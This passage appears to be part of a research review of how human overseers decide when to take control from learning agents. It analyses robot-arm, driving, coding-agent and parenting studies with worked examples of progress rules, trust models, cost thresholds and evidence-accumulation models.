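They describe overseers as stepping in when progress stalls, but with a negative δ, a stall is not enough and the value has to fall. We can calculate how far using their discount factor of 0.99. With a reward of 1 for success, a state d steps from success is worth 0.99^d. Suppose the task is to move a can, and nine steps ago the arm was 50 steps from success.

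| What the arm has done since | Steps from success now | Progress | Relative value of current action | Below δ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards success at full pace | 41 | +0.057 | 1.00 | No |
| Stayed still | 50 | 0 | 0.99 | No |
| Moved steadily away | 59 | −0.052 | 0.98 | No |
| Dropped the can and begun reaching for it again | 85 | −0.179 | 1.00 | Yes |

Only the dropped can counts as poor progress. The current action at that moment is perfect, so a rule that looks only at that action would miss the problem. But dropping the can was itself a single bad action a few steps earlier, so the fitted rule seems to detect recent failures more than stagnation, though learned values are noisier than this formula. A threshold near zero would presumably have produced too many false alarms, because a robot in training often makes no progress for a few steps without anyone stepping in.

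The next table shows how well each rule predicted takeovers in held-out data. *Precision* is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and *recall* is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Suboptimality of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

A random rule's precision equals the underlying takeover rate, so people took over at about 8.4% of steps. This implies that the progress rule flagged about 29% of steps, and that people took over at 17.5% of the flagged steps and 4.6% of the rest, nearly a fourfold difference. For the action rule, the rates were 11.4% and 6.9%. The current action therefore helped predict takeovers, but less than recent progress did.

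More than four out of five takeovers that the progress rule predicted never happened. This result may still overstate the rule's accuracy, because the appendix describes both the tuning data and the test data as held out, and they may be the same.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also checked whether simulated overseers would lead researchers to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people supervised six learning methods on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in total. A simulated overseer using the progress rule ranked the methods in the same order as the people did, a rank correlation of 1.0. A random ordering of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly. Rankings from simulated overseers that took over at random or in response to suboptimal actions agreed less well with the people's. But two of the methods failed to learn in the time available with real people, so their relative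 position means little. The simulated overseer using the progress rule took over with probability 0.60 after a large enough fall in value and 0.38 otherwise, so it was not very selective. The match is a good reason to use the rule for testing algorithms, but it is weaker evidence about how people decide.

### Why the current action may only look irrelevant

In the table of the arm's movements, the relative value of the current action runs only from 0.98 to 1.00, although one of the arms is moving steadily the wrong way. A single step is too short to do much harm. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that this happens generally when an agent acts in small steps:

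Q(s, a) = V(s) + a term proportional to the length of the step

If the agent decides twice as often, each action makes about half as much difference to the value. Once that difference is smaller than the error in the learned values, even the ranking of the actions becomes unreliable. Action values should therefore be nearly equal at takeovers and elsewhere in any fast control task, whatever the overseer is judging. Tallec and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing Q(s, a) − V(s) by the length of the step, which would also make the test of the current action fairer.

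Progress doesn't have this problem because it adds up many small differences. In a predictable world with no reward before success,

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) = Σ [Q(s_i, a_i) − V(s_i)] + (1 − γ) Σ V(s_{i+1})

where both sums run over the last k steps. Each term in square brackets is the amount by which one action fell short of the best available, and the last sum is the growth in value that comes from success being nearer. For the arm that stayed still, the shortfalls total −0.054 and the growth is 0.054, so progress is zero. An overseer who judged every action separately and kept a running total would therefore behave much like one who watched progress. The human data count against an overseer with no memory, but not against one who judges actions.

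An overseer who reacts slowly would produce a similar pattern, because the arm may have started to recover by the time they take control. To distinguish slow reactions from memory, one would have to look at the actions shortly before each takeover or measure the delay.

The instructions may also have shaped the result. The participants learned a protocol for intervening before they began, and the appendix describes them as stepping in when they judged the arm unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. The study followed the HIL-SERL procedure. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced that procedure, recommends intervening when the robot is stuck or heading for an unrecoverable or undesirable state, and doing so often at the start of training and less as the robot improves. People who have learned to watch for poor progress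 will probably respond to it, and the result might have been different if they had been told to stop any movement they disliked.

Finally, the values came from the reference agent rather than the participants. A participant who plans to grasp the can from the left may see good progress where the values of a reference agent that grasps from the right show none. This mismatch probably lowers the precision of both rules, and there is no obvious reason why it would favour the progress rule.

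### Evidence from other tasks

People who supervise software agents give both single actions and a lack of recent progress as reasons for stepping in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people complete web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. The participants stepped in after single wrong actions, such as choosing a location filter before finishing a product search. They also stepped in when the agent was stuck or kept repeating itself.

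These takeovers were hard to predict. Guo and colleagues trained language models on the web page, the proposed action and everything that had happened so far. The best model reached an F1, a score that combines precision and recall, of 0.302, while predicting a takeover at every step scored 0.257. On the robot arm, the progress rule's F1 works out at 0.27, against 0.15 for always predicting a takeover. Some participants almost never intervened, some alternated with the agent throughout, and others stepped in late and finished the task themselves, so a single δ is unlikely to fit everyone.

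Robot operators also mention progress, along with other reasons to intervene. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, list the situations in which HIL-SERL needs a human: the arm oscillates around one spot, keeps moving away from its target, risks hitting an obstacle, or gets stuck near the target. They replaced the human with automatic triggers. One uses recent progress and detects when the arm has advanced less than 5 mm along a demonstrated path in 20 steps. Another uses current position and detects when the arm is more than 2 cm from the path. With both triggers, the robot learned at least as fast as with a human on five of six tasks. Neither recent progress nor current position describes a possible collision well, because the operator has to act before anything has gone wrong.

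*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that past behaviour can affect how people judge an identical action. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares, and rated each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. Participants gave its first step an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had always taken the roundabout route and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best one. Bad past behaviour therefore raised the rating, even though poor recent progress makes a takeover more likely. Participants were apparently comparing the step with what they had come to expect of the dog, much as people gave an incompetent robot arm the benefit of the doubt.

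When people compare two recordings, they also seem to care about how the situation changed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a car that speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has lost no reward, but its prospects have become much worse. The paper finds that a model which includes this change in value describes people's preferences better than one that only adds up rewards.

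Failures can also matter because of what they imply about the next attempt. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over*, model a parent who watches a child struggle with a task. The parent's estimate p of the child's chance of success falls with each failure, and the parent takes over when letting the child continue is worth less than stepping in. Without discounting, their model reduces to a simple rule:

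take over if p × (extra reward if the child succeeds alone) < cost of waiting for another attempt

For example, suppose the extra reward is 4 and the cost is 1. A parent who starts with an estimate of 1/2 might lower it to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 after successive failures. The parent would take over after the third failure, even if that attempt looked exactly like the first, because 4 × 1/5 is 0.8, which is less than the cost.

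Teegavarapu and colleagues cite this work in support of their progress rule, but the parent in the model still compares an expected value with a threshold. The parent resembles MILE's overseer, except that the parent's forecast changes as they watch. In an experiment with 60 parents and children putting on hockey clothes, parents did more of the steps themselves when they thought the child was less capable or when the step was harder. Shachnai and colleagues didn't record whether parents lost confidence after each failed attempt, so the experiment doesn't test that part of the model.

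### What to compare with the threshold

All of this evidence is consistent with a threshold, and the progress rule itself uses one. The evidence suggests that the quantity an overseer compares with the threshold depends on the last several steps as well as the current one. That quantity could be progress, a running total of mistakes, or a forecast that falls with each failure, and the robot arm data don't distinguish between them.

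However, a realistic rule would need to include the level of value as well as recent changes in it. A cart that blocks a fire exit all afternoon has a low value that never changes. Its progress is zero, so the fitted rule gives no special reason to move it, although any sensible overseer would.

The choice of rule also affects what an engineer can infer when the overseer does nothing. Suppose the overseer follows the progress rule without error, δ is −2, and the cart moves from one spot to another within the window without the overseer taking control. The new spot is then worth at most 2 less than the old one. Under the basic rule, the same inaction would show only that the cart's actions at both spots were above tolerance. Under the progress rule, the engineer can infer nothing about the level of value, because adding 100 to the value of every spot would leave progress unchanged. An engineer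 who applies the basic rule to an overseer who judges progress will mistake inaction during a slow decline for approval.

### How good the corrections were

People in the study often did not control the arm well after taking over. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action by dividing the time success would take after it by the time it would take after the reference agent's action. A perfect action scores 1. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for complete demonstrations.

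The size of these averages is hard to interpret because the same mistake scores higher the closer the arm is to success. One step in the wrong direction scores only 1.04 when the arm is 50 steps away (52 steps instead of 50), but 3 when it is one step away (three steps instead of one). The average of 3.16 must therefore come largely from moments close to success, from rare disasters, or from errors in the reference agent's values for movements it would never make itself.

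Two other measures are easier to interpret. In 83.0% of stretches of human control, the person made slower progress than the reference agent would have, and in 30.1% they lost progress. The human's action also had a higher value than the arm's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Disagreement about method may explain part of the shortfall, since the fully trained arm often solved the task differently from the person who had supervised it. The controls may also have been awkward to use.

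*ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots from human takeovers, also treats those takeovers as a mixture of good and bad control. It cites a finding that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot's hand jump and perform worse afterwards.

By the reference agent's values, the human's action was no better than the arm's in 30–48% of corrections. An overseer who accurately judged the value gap would have had little reason to take over in those cases. Perhaps people overrate their own control, or take over to break a deadlock without having a better movement ready. This is a problem for models that assume a near-optimal overseer. EIL's copying loss requires the overseer's action to score higher than every alternative. MILE uses one policy to represent both how the overseer acts and what they value, so it treats a clumsy correction as a preference. RLIF's simulated overseer can at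 least be better at judging actions than at choosing them.

Poor corrections also change which learning method looks best. In simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues, HG-DAgger and other methods that copy the overseer were competitive when the overseer always succeeded at the task, but fell behind when the overseer succeeded only about half the time.

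## What operators weigh before taking over

By the reference agent's values, people who took over the simulated robot arm often did no better than the arm. Perhaps they expected to. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have treated an overseer's confidence in their own skill as part of the takeover decision since the early 1990s. (Their papers call the overseer an "operator" and the agent "automation".)

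### Trust against self-confidence

In the classic experiments, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could put under manual or automatic control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that participants in the 1992 experiment completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and that a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray concluded that people choose manual control when their confidence in their own skill exceeds their trust in the automation.

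Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence, and Lee fitted a time-series model to how much they used each automatic controller. A simplified version of such a model is

use now = φ × use on the last trial + A × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

where φ measures habit and A measures how strongly the difference between trust and self-confidence matters. For illustration, let φ be 0.5, A be 5 and the bias be 30. Someone whose trust is 2 points above their self-confidence settles at 80% automatic control. If a fault pushes their trust to 2 points below, their use of the automation falls to 60%, 50% and 45% over the next three trials, and eventually to 40%.

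Lee's model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers, and it also worked in an experiment with different faults. The personal biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. Habit and bias can account for a good part of these high percentages, because someone who always leaves the heater on automatic is easy to predict, whatever they think of the automation.

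Later studies mostly support the idea that operators weigh their trust in automation against their self-confidence. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews these studies and adds three experiments, all of which linked the difference between trust and self-confidence to how much people used the automation. People don't follow this rule exactly, since participants in a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer sometimes used automation even when they trusted it less than themselves. Trust alone is a much weaker predictor, and its average correlation with reliance on automation was small in the studies Patton collected.

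Operators decide whether to take over based on how good they think they are at the task. Riley found in 1995 that self-confidence influenced the use of automation but was a poor guide to competence. In a 2003 route-planning study by de Vries and colleagues, people who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use the automated planner than people who planned well. Patton's warehouse experiment fits this pattern, since a harder version of the task did not lower people's self-confidence or change how much they used the automation.

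Trust corresponds roughly to the value an overseer expects from the agent, and self-confidence to the value they expect from their own control. But MILE's formula assumes overseers know how good their own actions will be. Suppose two overseers of the cart agree about the value of everything it does, and each takes over whenever they expect to do better.

| Overseer | Value expected from own driving | Cart drifts (worth 6) | Cart heads for the wall (worth 2) |
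|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with the joystick | 8 | Takes over | Takes over |
| Afraid of the joystick | 1 | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

An agent that treats takeovers as pure value judgments, with a tolerance of 4, would infer that the practised overseer values drifting at less than 4 and that the frightened one finds heading for the wall acceptable. If the frightened overseer practised for a month, their values would appear to change, even though only their confidence had changed. An engineer could check for this by asking overseers to drive the cart for a while and rate how well they expect to do.

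Faults can mislead the agent too. In Lee's first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials, so an operator may keep manual control of a pump that is working properly again. The agent would then learn that normal pumping is unacceptable.

### The cost-ratio threshold

An overseer who has some doubt about the agent must decide how much doubt justifies taking over. In signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on unclear evidence, this threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

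Let p be the probability that the agent will fail if the overseer leaves it alone. Let N be the cost of a needless takeover and M the cost of a missed failure, each measured against the cost of the right decision in the same situation. Taking over then has an average cost of (1 − p)N, and leaving the agent alone has an average cost of pM. The overseer should take over when

pM > (1 − p)N

which rearranges to

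p > N / (N + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Usually a missed failure is far worse, and the threshold is much lower.

Suppose a crash is a loss of 20, and taking over always prevents it but loses 1 in effort and delay. A needless takeover loses 1, so N is 1. A missed failure loses 20 instead of 1, so M is 19. The threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

The overseer also needs to estimate p. Suppose the cart would crash on 1% of its runs if nobody stepped in, and it veers early in 80% of those runs and 5% of the others. In 10,000 runs, it veers in 80 of the 100 that would end in a crash and in 495 of the 9,900 that would not. When the overseer sees the cart veer, the probability of a crash is therefore 80/575, or about 14%. This is well above the 5% threshold, so the overseer should take over every time the cart veers, even though 86% of these takeovers will be needless.

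When an operator takes over because the cart veers, the takeover reflects a sound judgment of veering in general, but it doesn't reliably show whether that particular veer was dangerous. If the cart treats every takeover as a judgment of what it was actually going to do, it will learn to avoid harmless veers as well as dangerous ones.

The threshold can also move for reasons unrelated to driving. If the overseer has to fill in a form after each takeover, and the total loss from taking over rises from 1 to 4, then N is 4, M is 16 and the threshold is 20%. The overseer now lets the cart veer, and an agent that treats the overseer's decisions as judgments of value alone will infer that veering has become acceptable. If the loss from taking over is 1 but a load of glassware raises the loss from a crash to 100, the threshold falls to 1%. Here the value of veering really has fallen, and the agent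 can learn this if its description of the state includes the load.

Drivers seem to weigh gains, losses and probabilities in roughly this way when they have enough time. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from decisions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. In two simulator studies with 54 participants each, drivers then decided how to respond to an automated car's suggestions. The best decision had the highest average of gains and losses, weighted by how often the car's suggestions were right. Drivers came close to the best decision when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide. With less time, they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested.

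An agent trained on the hurried decisions would overestimate how much drivers will give up to avoid a small risk. However, the drivers in these studies were responding to a suggestion, and someone who has to notice the problem unprompted may behave differently.

### When the overseer wants the agent to try

An overseer may tolerate poor performance because they want the agent to learn. In the model by Shachnai and colleagues, the parent values what the child gains by finishing alone. The study took place in a museum, where each parent read a note before the children put on hockey clothes. Half of the parents read that getting dressed builds skills such as problem-solving, and the rest read that dressing up would help the child engage with the museum.

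Parents who had read a note about learning did fewer of the 11 steps for their children. The note seemed to matter mostly to parents who doubted their child's ability, though that difference was only marginally significant. Similarly, parents with a low opinion of their child's skill took over more often when steps were harder, but parents with a high opinion did not.

In the model, the learning note increases the reward for the child's success. Shachnai and colleagues set this reward to 1 without the note and found that adding 20 for learning fitted the data best, with a penalty for waiting of 0.001 per second. Under the model's takeover rule, a parent should step in when the estimated chance of success in the next second falls below 1 in 1,000 without the note, or 1 in 21,000 with it.

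These numbers are hard to take literally. If children complete a step in 20 seconds on average and a parent rates their child's ability at 2 out of 5, the model sets the initial chance of success at (1/20)⁴ per second, or 1 in 160,000, which would mean about 44 hours of trying. With estimates this low, only an enormous reward could make such parents wait, which is probably why the fitted value of learning came out so large. The experiment supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

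For an overseer who follows the basic rule, the value of letting the agent try lowers τ. Suppose the cart practises in a padded corridor, and the overseer values letting it find its own way at 3. This lowers τ from 4 to 1, so the overseer doesn't step in even when the cart heads for the wall, an action worth 2. An agent that assumes τ is 4 will conclude that heading for walls is good enough, and may then do it in a hospital. An overseer in a hurry causes the opposite error by taking over from a cart that is slow but otherwise fine, which leads the agent to undervalue driving slowly.

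### Novices and experts watching the same robot

If takeovers depended only on the value of the agent's behaviour, people with the same goal who watched the same robot should step in at about the same time. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues came close to testing this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). They asked 27 people to help a simulated tracked robot explore as much as possible of four tunnels. The robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened, which they could do once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to.

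The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. Novices mentioned obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. People with more experience gave the robot time to recover. One intermediate participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovers by itself in that time. All the participants had the same task, so the difference in timing probably came from what they expected the robot to do.

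The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Each person made four of the 108 interventions, but the analysis treats them all as independent, which usually makes differences between groups seem more certain than they are. The study also had only five experienced participants.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention. The robot covered more ground with help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, where the robot didn't get into serious difficulty until late in the run, it did better without human help.

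Trust and self-confidence may explain this. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediate participants only 4.2. Under Lee and Moray's rule, confident people who don't trust the robot would take over early, and people who either trust it more or doubt themselves would take over later. That matches the order of the groups, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure trust, so this explanation is a guess.

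An agent trained on the novices' takeovers would learn to avoid pauses it would have recovered from. An agent trained on the experienced participants' takeovers might learn that being stuck against a wall for several seconds is acceptable, when those participants were only waiting to see whether it would get free. A log that mixed both groups' takeovers would look like the record of one very inconsistent overseer.

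### How often people interrupt coding agents

With coding agents, experience seems to have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is everything it does in response to one prompt), and more experienced users in about 9%. Yet users also let the agent act without asking for approval more often as they gain experience, in roughly 20% of sessions when they are new and over 40% by their 750th session.

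According to Anthropic, newcomers interrupt less often because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People who stop using the product drop out of the data, and those who stay may have interrupted more often from the start.

A turn also contains more work when the user knows the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, finds that the agent takes about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices. Combining these figures with the interruption rates gives about 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions for experts and 1 for novices. The comparison is rough because one study measures experience with the product and the other knowledge of the task. Still, experienced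 users may interrupt more per turn simply because each turn contains more actions.

Many interruptions have little to do with the quality of the agent's latest action. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
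| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions. Some users stop the agent because they already have what they need, and an agent that treats every interruption as negative feedback would learn to avoid whatever satisfied them. It would also learn to avoid work that was correct when it began, if the user stopped it because the requirements changed.

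The lack of an interruption is an even less reliable sign. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. After another 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. So nearly half of uninterrupted turns still led to a complaint. A language model labelled the complaints, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical, but neither problem easily explains a gap this large.

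Some of these users presumably saw the mistake and found it easier to wait, while others could not have known about it until they ran the code. In both cases, a method that treats each uninterrupted turn as good enough would reward work that the user was about to reject, unless it took the next message into account.

Sometimes a user quits without sending another message. Anthropic found that among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure without any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A novice who gives up and closes the window leaves no takeover in the log, so an agent that treats silence as approval would count the session as a success.

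## Takeover as the end of evidence accumulation

An operator who waits 20 seconds to see whether a stuck robot frees itself is making up their mind over time. Most of the takeover rules so far can't describe this because they treat each moment as a separate decision. Psychologists can describe it with a standard family of models in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to act on.

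### The drift-diffusion model

The best known of these evidence accumulation models is the *drift-diffusion model*. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, describe its parts, which for a takeover would be:

- the *starting point*, z: how much evidence against the agent the overseer has at the outset, for example from a bad run yesterday
- the *drift*, v: the average rate at which evidence grows
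- the *noise*, σ: the size of the random ups and downs around that rate
- the *bound*, a: the amount of evidence at which the overseer decides to take over
- the *non-decision time*: the time it takes to see what is happening and, after the decision, to move a hand

Over a short time dt, the evidence E changes by

dE = v dt + σ dW

where dW is a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of dt.

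Suppose the overseer watches the cart in half-second steps, and each step adds the value gap to the evidence. The gap is 0 when the cart stays central, 3 when it drifts and 7 when it heads for the wall. The evidence starts at 0, and the overseer decides to take control when it reaches the bound of 10, then needs one more step to reach the joystick.

| Step | Cart's action | Value gap | Noise | Total evidence |
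|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drift | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Stay central | 0 | +0.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Drift | 3 | +0.3 | 6.2 |
| 4 | Drift | 3 | −0.8 | 8.4 |
| 5 | Drift | 3 | +0.6 | 12.0 |

The total passes the bound at step 5, and the overseer has control at step 6. No single drift would have been enough to pass the bound. Under the basic rule, the overseer would have let the cart drift indefinitely. Worse behaviour leads to a faster takeover. Without noise, the total reaches the bound in two steps if the cart heads for the wall and in four if it drifts constantly.

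This overseer never forgets a fault. At least seven of the models that Bontje and colleagues reviewed avoid this by including a *leak*, so that old evidence fades. If a fifth of the evidence fades at each step, constant drifting pushes the total towards 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 and leads to a takeover at the fifth step. A milder habit with a gap of 1.5 pushes the total towards only 7.5, so the overseer never takes over. If all the evidence fades at each step, only the current action counts, and the model reduces to a one-step threshold on the value gap. The progress rule fitted to robot operators falls between these extremes, with a memory of exactly nine steps.

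### Where the error curve might come from

Some versions of the model have two bounds, one for taking over and one for deciding to leave the agent alone. With the bounds at a and −a and a start halfway between them, the probability of ending at the takeover bound is

P(takeover) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/σ²))

If the drift is proportional to τ − Q(s, a), this is the logistic curve of graded error. Accumulation may therefore explain the curve's shape, and it also predicts how long the decision takes. The average time is (a/v) × tanh(va/σ²), or a²/σ² when the drift is zero. The table uses σ = 1, a drift equal to half the distance from the tolerance, and times in seconds.

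| Cart's action | Q(s, a) | Takeover probability, a = 1 | Mean time | Takeover probability, a = 2 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay central | 9 | 0.007 | 0.39 | Less than 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Drift near the wall | 6 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 1.93 |
| An action exactly at tolerance | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Head for the wall | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.93 |

Decisions take longest when the options are close in value. Doubling the bound halves the error scale b but slows decisions, so an overseer's error rate may depend on how hurried they are. Decision times also help distinguish a careful overseer with weak evidence from a hasty one with strong evidence. The two can make the same choices equally often, but the careful one takes longer.

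In *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, Ding, Hu and colleagues fitted a two-bound model to 7,200 decisions by 30 people. The participants watched clips of an automated car approaching a difficult spot, then had six seconds to press a button for trust or distrust before they saw the outcome. When the car was more reliable, they decided faster and the fitted drift towards trust was stronger. The model's decision times closely matched the participants', but this was a fairly easy test because Ding and colleagues fitted the parameters separately for each of the 15 combinations of scenario and reliability.

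In this experiment, participants decided after the clip had ended, and they all had to answer. A driver supervising a moving car can put off the decision for the whole journey. A single bound, for taking over, is therefore more natural for driving, and the model then predicts only the time of the takeover.

### Drivers who build up distrust

In *Accumulating Distrust*, Kamaraj and Lee (2022) proposed an evidence accumulation model of drivers who stop using automation. The evidence is the difference between how the car drives and how the driver would. They simulated a conservative driver who was either attentive or inattentive, in a car that drove either conservatively or aggressively. Inattentive drivers gave up on the automation less, as expected if they gathered less evidence. The car's style made no significant difference, which is odd because the model treats a mismatch in style as evidence.

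Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, fitted the model to people following another car. Every tenth of a second, the driver's distrust E changes as follows:

E(t) = E(t − 1) + d × U(t) + 0.1 × ε(t)

U(t) = w₁ × (difference in spacing) + w₂ × (difference in relative speed) + w₃ × (expected lateness)

Here d is the driver's personal drift rate and ε is random noise. The differences are between the automation's driving and the driver's own, and lateness stands for time pressure. All three quantities are scaled to a common range, and their weights add up to 1. The driver takes over when E exceeds a personal bound.

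For example, suppose a driver has d = 1, a starting point of 5 and a bound of 65, and U stays at 0.2. The evidence grows by 2 a second and reaches the bound after 30 seconds. If U rises to 0.6 after 15 seconds, because the car brakes later than the driver would, the driver takes over at 20 seconds instead of 30.

The spacing and speed terms ignore direction, so distrust builds up as much when the car keeps a longer gap than the driver would as when it follows too closely by the same amount. Treating U as a value gap requires assuming that drivers like their own driving best. Since U is never negative and accumulated distrust doesn't decay, good driving can't restore trust, and any lasting mismatch ends in a takeover if the journey is long enough.

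Zhong and colleagues recruited 48 people for a driving simulator. Each drove once by hand, to show their own style, and then with an aggressive and a conservative version of the automation. They could switch the automation on or off with a button. Each drive lasted about three minutes and followed a highway where roadworks closed one lane and the car ahead slowed down and sped up again. Participants imagined they were going to a work meeting. They earned a bonus for arriving in under three minutes without breaking the speed limit or crashing, and lost part of it for arriving late.

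This design should have produced 96 automated drives, but Zhong and colleagues report 48. Drivers took over in 34 of them, 19 with the conservative automation and 15 with the aggressive one. The researchers excluded five drives, four because of lane changes and one because the driver took over at the start. That left 29 takeovers in what they count as 44 usable drives, although 48 minus five is 43. Either way, about two-thirds of the usable drives ended in a voluntary takeover.

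They fit the model with *approximate Bayesian computation*, which uses trial and error instead of a formula for the probability of the data. The computer draws a set of parameters at random from a wide range, simulates a drive with them, and keeps the set if the simulated takeover is close enough to the real one. After many repetitions, the sets it has kept show which parameters are compatible with the data.

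### Sensitive or impatient?

Among the surviving parameter sets, a high drift rate tended to go with a high bound. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that drivers who gather evidence faster also require more of it. But the same correlation would appear if the data were not enough to estimate the two parameters separately, and a short calculation suggests they were not.

Consider two drivers who both start at 5 and face a constant U of 0.2:

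| Driver | Drift rate d | Bound | Average takeover time | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to notice, impatient | 0.5 | 35 | 30 s | 1.7 s |
| Quick to notice, patient | 1 | 65 | 30 s | 0.9 s |

The average takeover time depends only on the distance to the bound divided by the drift. The drivers differ in how much their takeover times would vary if they repeated the same drive (the table assumes that ε has a variance of 1). Measuring that spread would require many takeovers by the same person in the same situation, but each participant had at most two automated drives.

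The starting point is even less certain. Its surviving values were spread almost evenly over the whole allowed range, so the researchers conclude that the starting point has little effect on takeovers. Bontje and colleagues explain the spread differently, arguing that in a one-bound model only the distance from start to bound matters. A driver who starts at 0 with a bound of 60 takes over at the same moment as a driver who starts at 8 with a bound of 68.

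Zhong and colleagues can accept this ambiguity because they mainly needed to predict takeovers to train a car controller that provokes fewer of them. But an impatient driver might relax if the car explained its actions, while a driver who notices every small difference might only be happy with a car that drives as they do. An independent measure would help to tell the two apart. Three of the studies in the traffic review checked their fitted models against brain signals or confidence ratings, and researchers could similarly ask drivers to rate their trust during the drive.

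The fit is also only weak evidence that drivers accumulate distrust, because the model has five adjustable parameters, each drive provides at most one takeover time, and Zhong and colleagues did not compare the model with a fixed threshold.

### Predictions about timing

Takeover times should be spread differently if overseers accumulate evidence than if they decide afresh at each step. Suppose an agent behaves equally badly throughout, and overseers take over after five seconds on average. If they decide ten times a second with the same small probability of taking over each time, about 18% of takeovers will come in the first second, more than in any later second. In an accumulation model with the same average (a distance of 10 to the bound, a drift of 2 per second and σ = 2), fewer than one in 10,000 will come that early. Most will cluster later, followed by a long tail.

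Takeovers in the simulator surged between 30 and 50 seconds. But the cars were then recovering from the slowdown ahead, which is probably when the automation's driving bothered people most, so a one-step threshold could produce the same surge.

In *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 64 drivers each complete eight simulated trials in which an alarm told them to take over before a construction site. A drift-diffusion model with a falling bound reproduced the distribution of response times well. Its average error was 0.076 seconds, compared with 0.251 seconds for a version that ignored differences between drivers and conditions. However, they measured these errors on the same data they used for fitting, and the drivers didn't have to decide whether to take over, because the alarm told them to.

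In the fitted model, experienced drivers had a bound about 7% higher than novices, which would fit the experienced robot operators who waited longer before helping. But Sheng and colleagues had decided in advance that experience would affect only the bound, speed and visibility only the drift, and the car's reputation for reliability only the non-decision time. Putting every influence into the drift gave a larger error, 0.216 seconds. They did not try other ways of dividing the influences, such as letting experience affect the drift and letting speed affect the bound.

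The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) finds that drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations. This is consistent with both evidence accumulation and a fixed threshold, because a fast-growing danger also crosses a fixed threshold sooner. To distinguish the two models, one has to look at how large the danger is when the person responds.

Suppose the cart's distance from the centre line grows at a steady rate r, in metres per second. An overseer with a fixed threshold acts at the same distance whatever the rate. An overseer who adds up the distance over time has accumulated rt²/2 after t seconds. With a bound of 2, they act after √(4/r) seconds, when the distance is √(4r):

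| Growth in distance | Accumulation | Fixed threshold of 1.33 m, plus a delay of 0.67 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | Acts after 2.00 s, at 2.0 m | Acts after 2.00 s, at 2.0 m |
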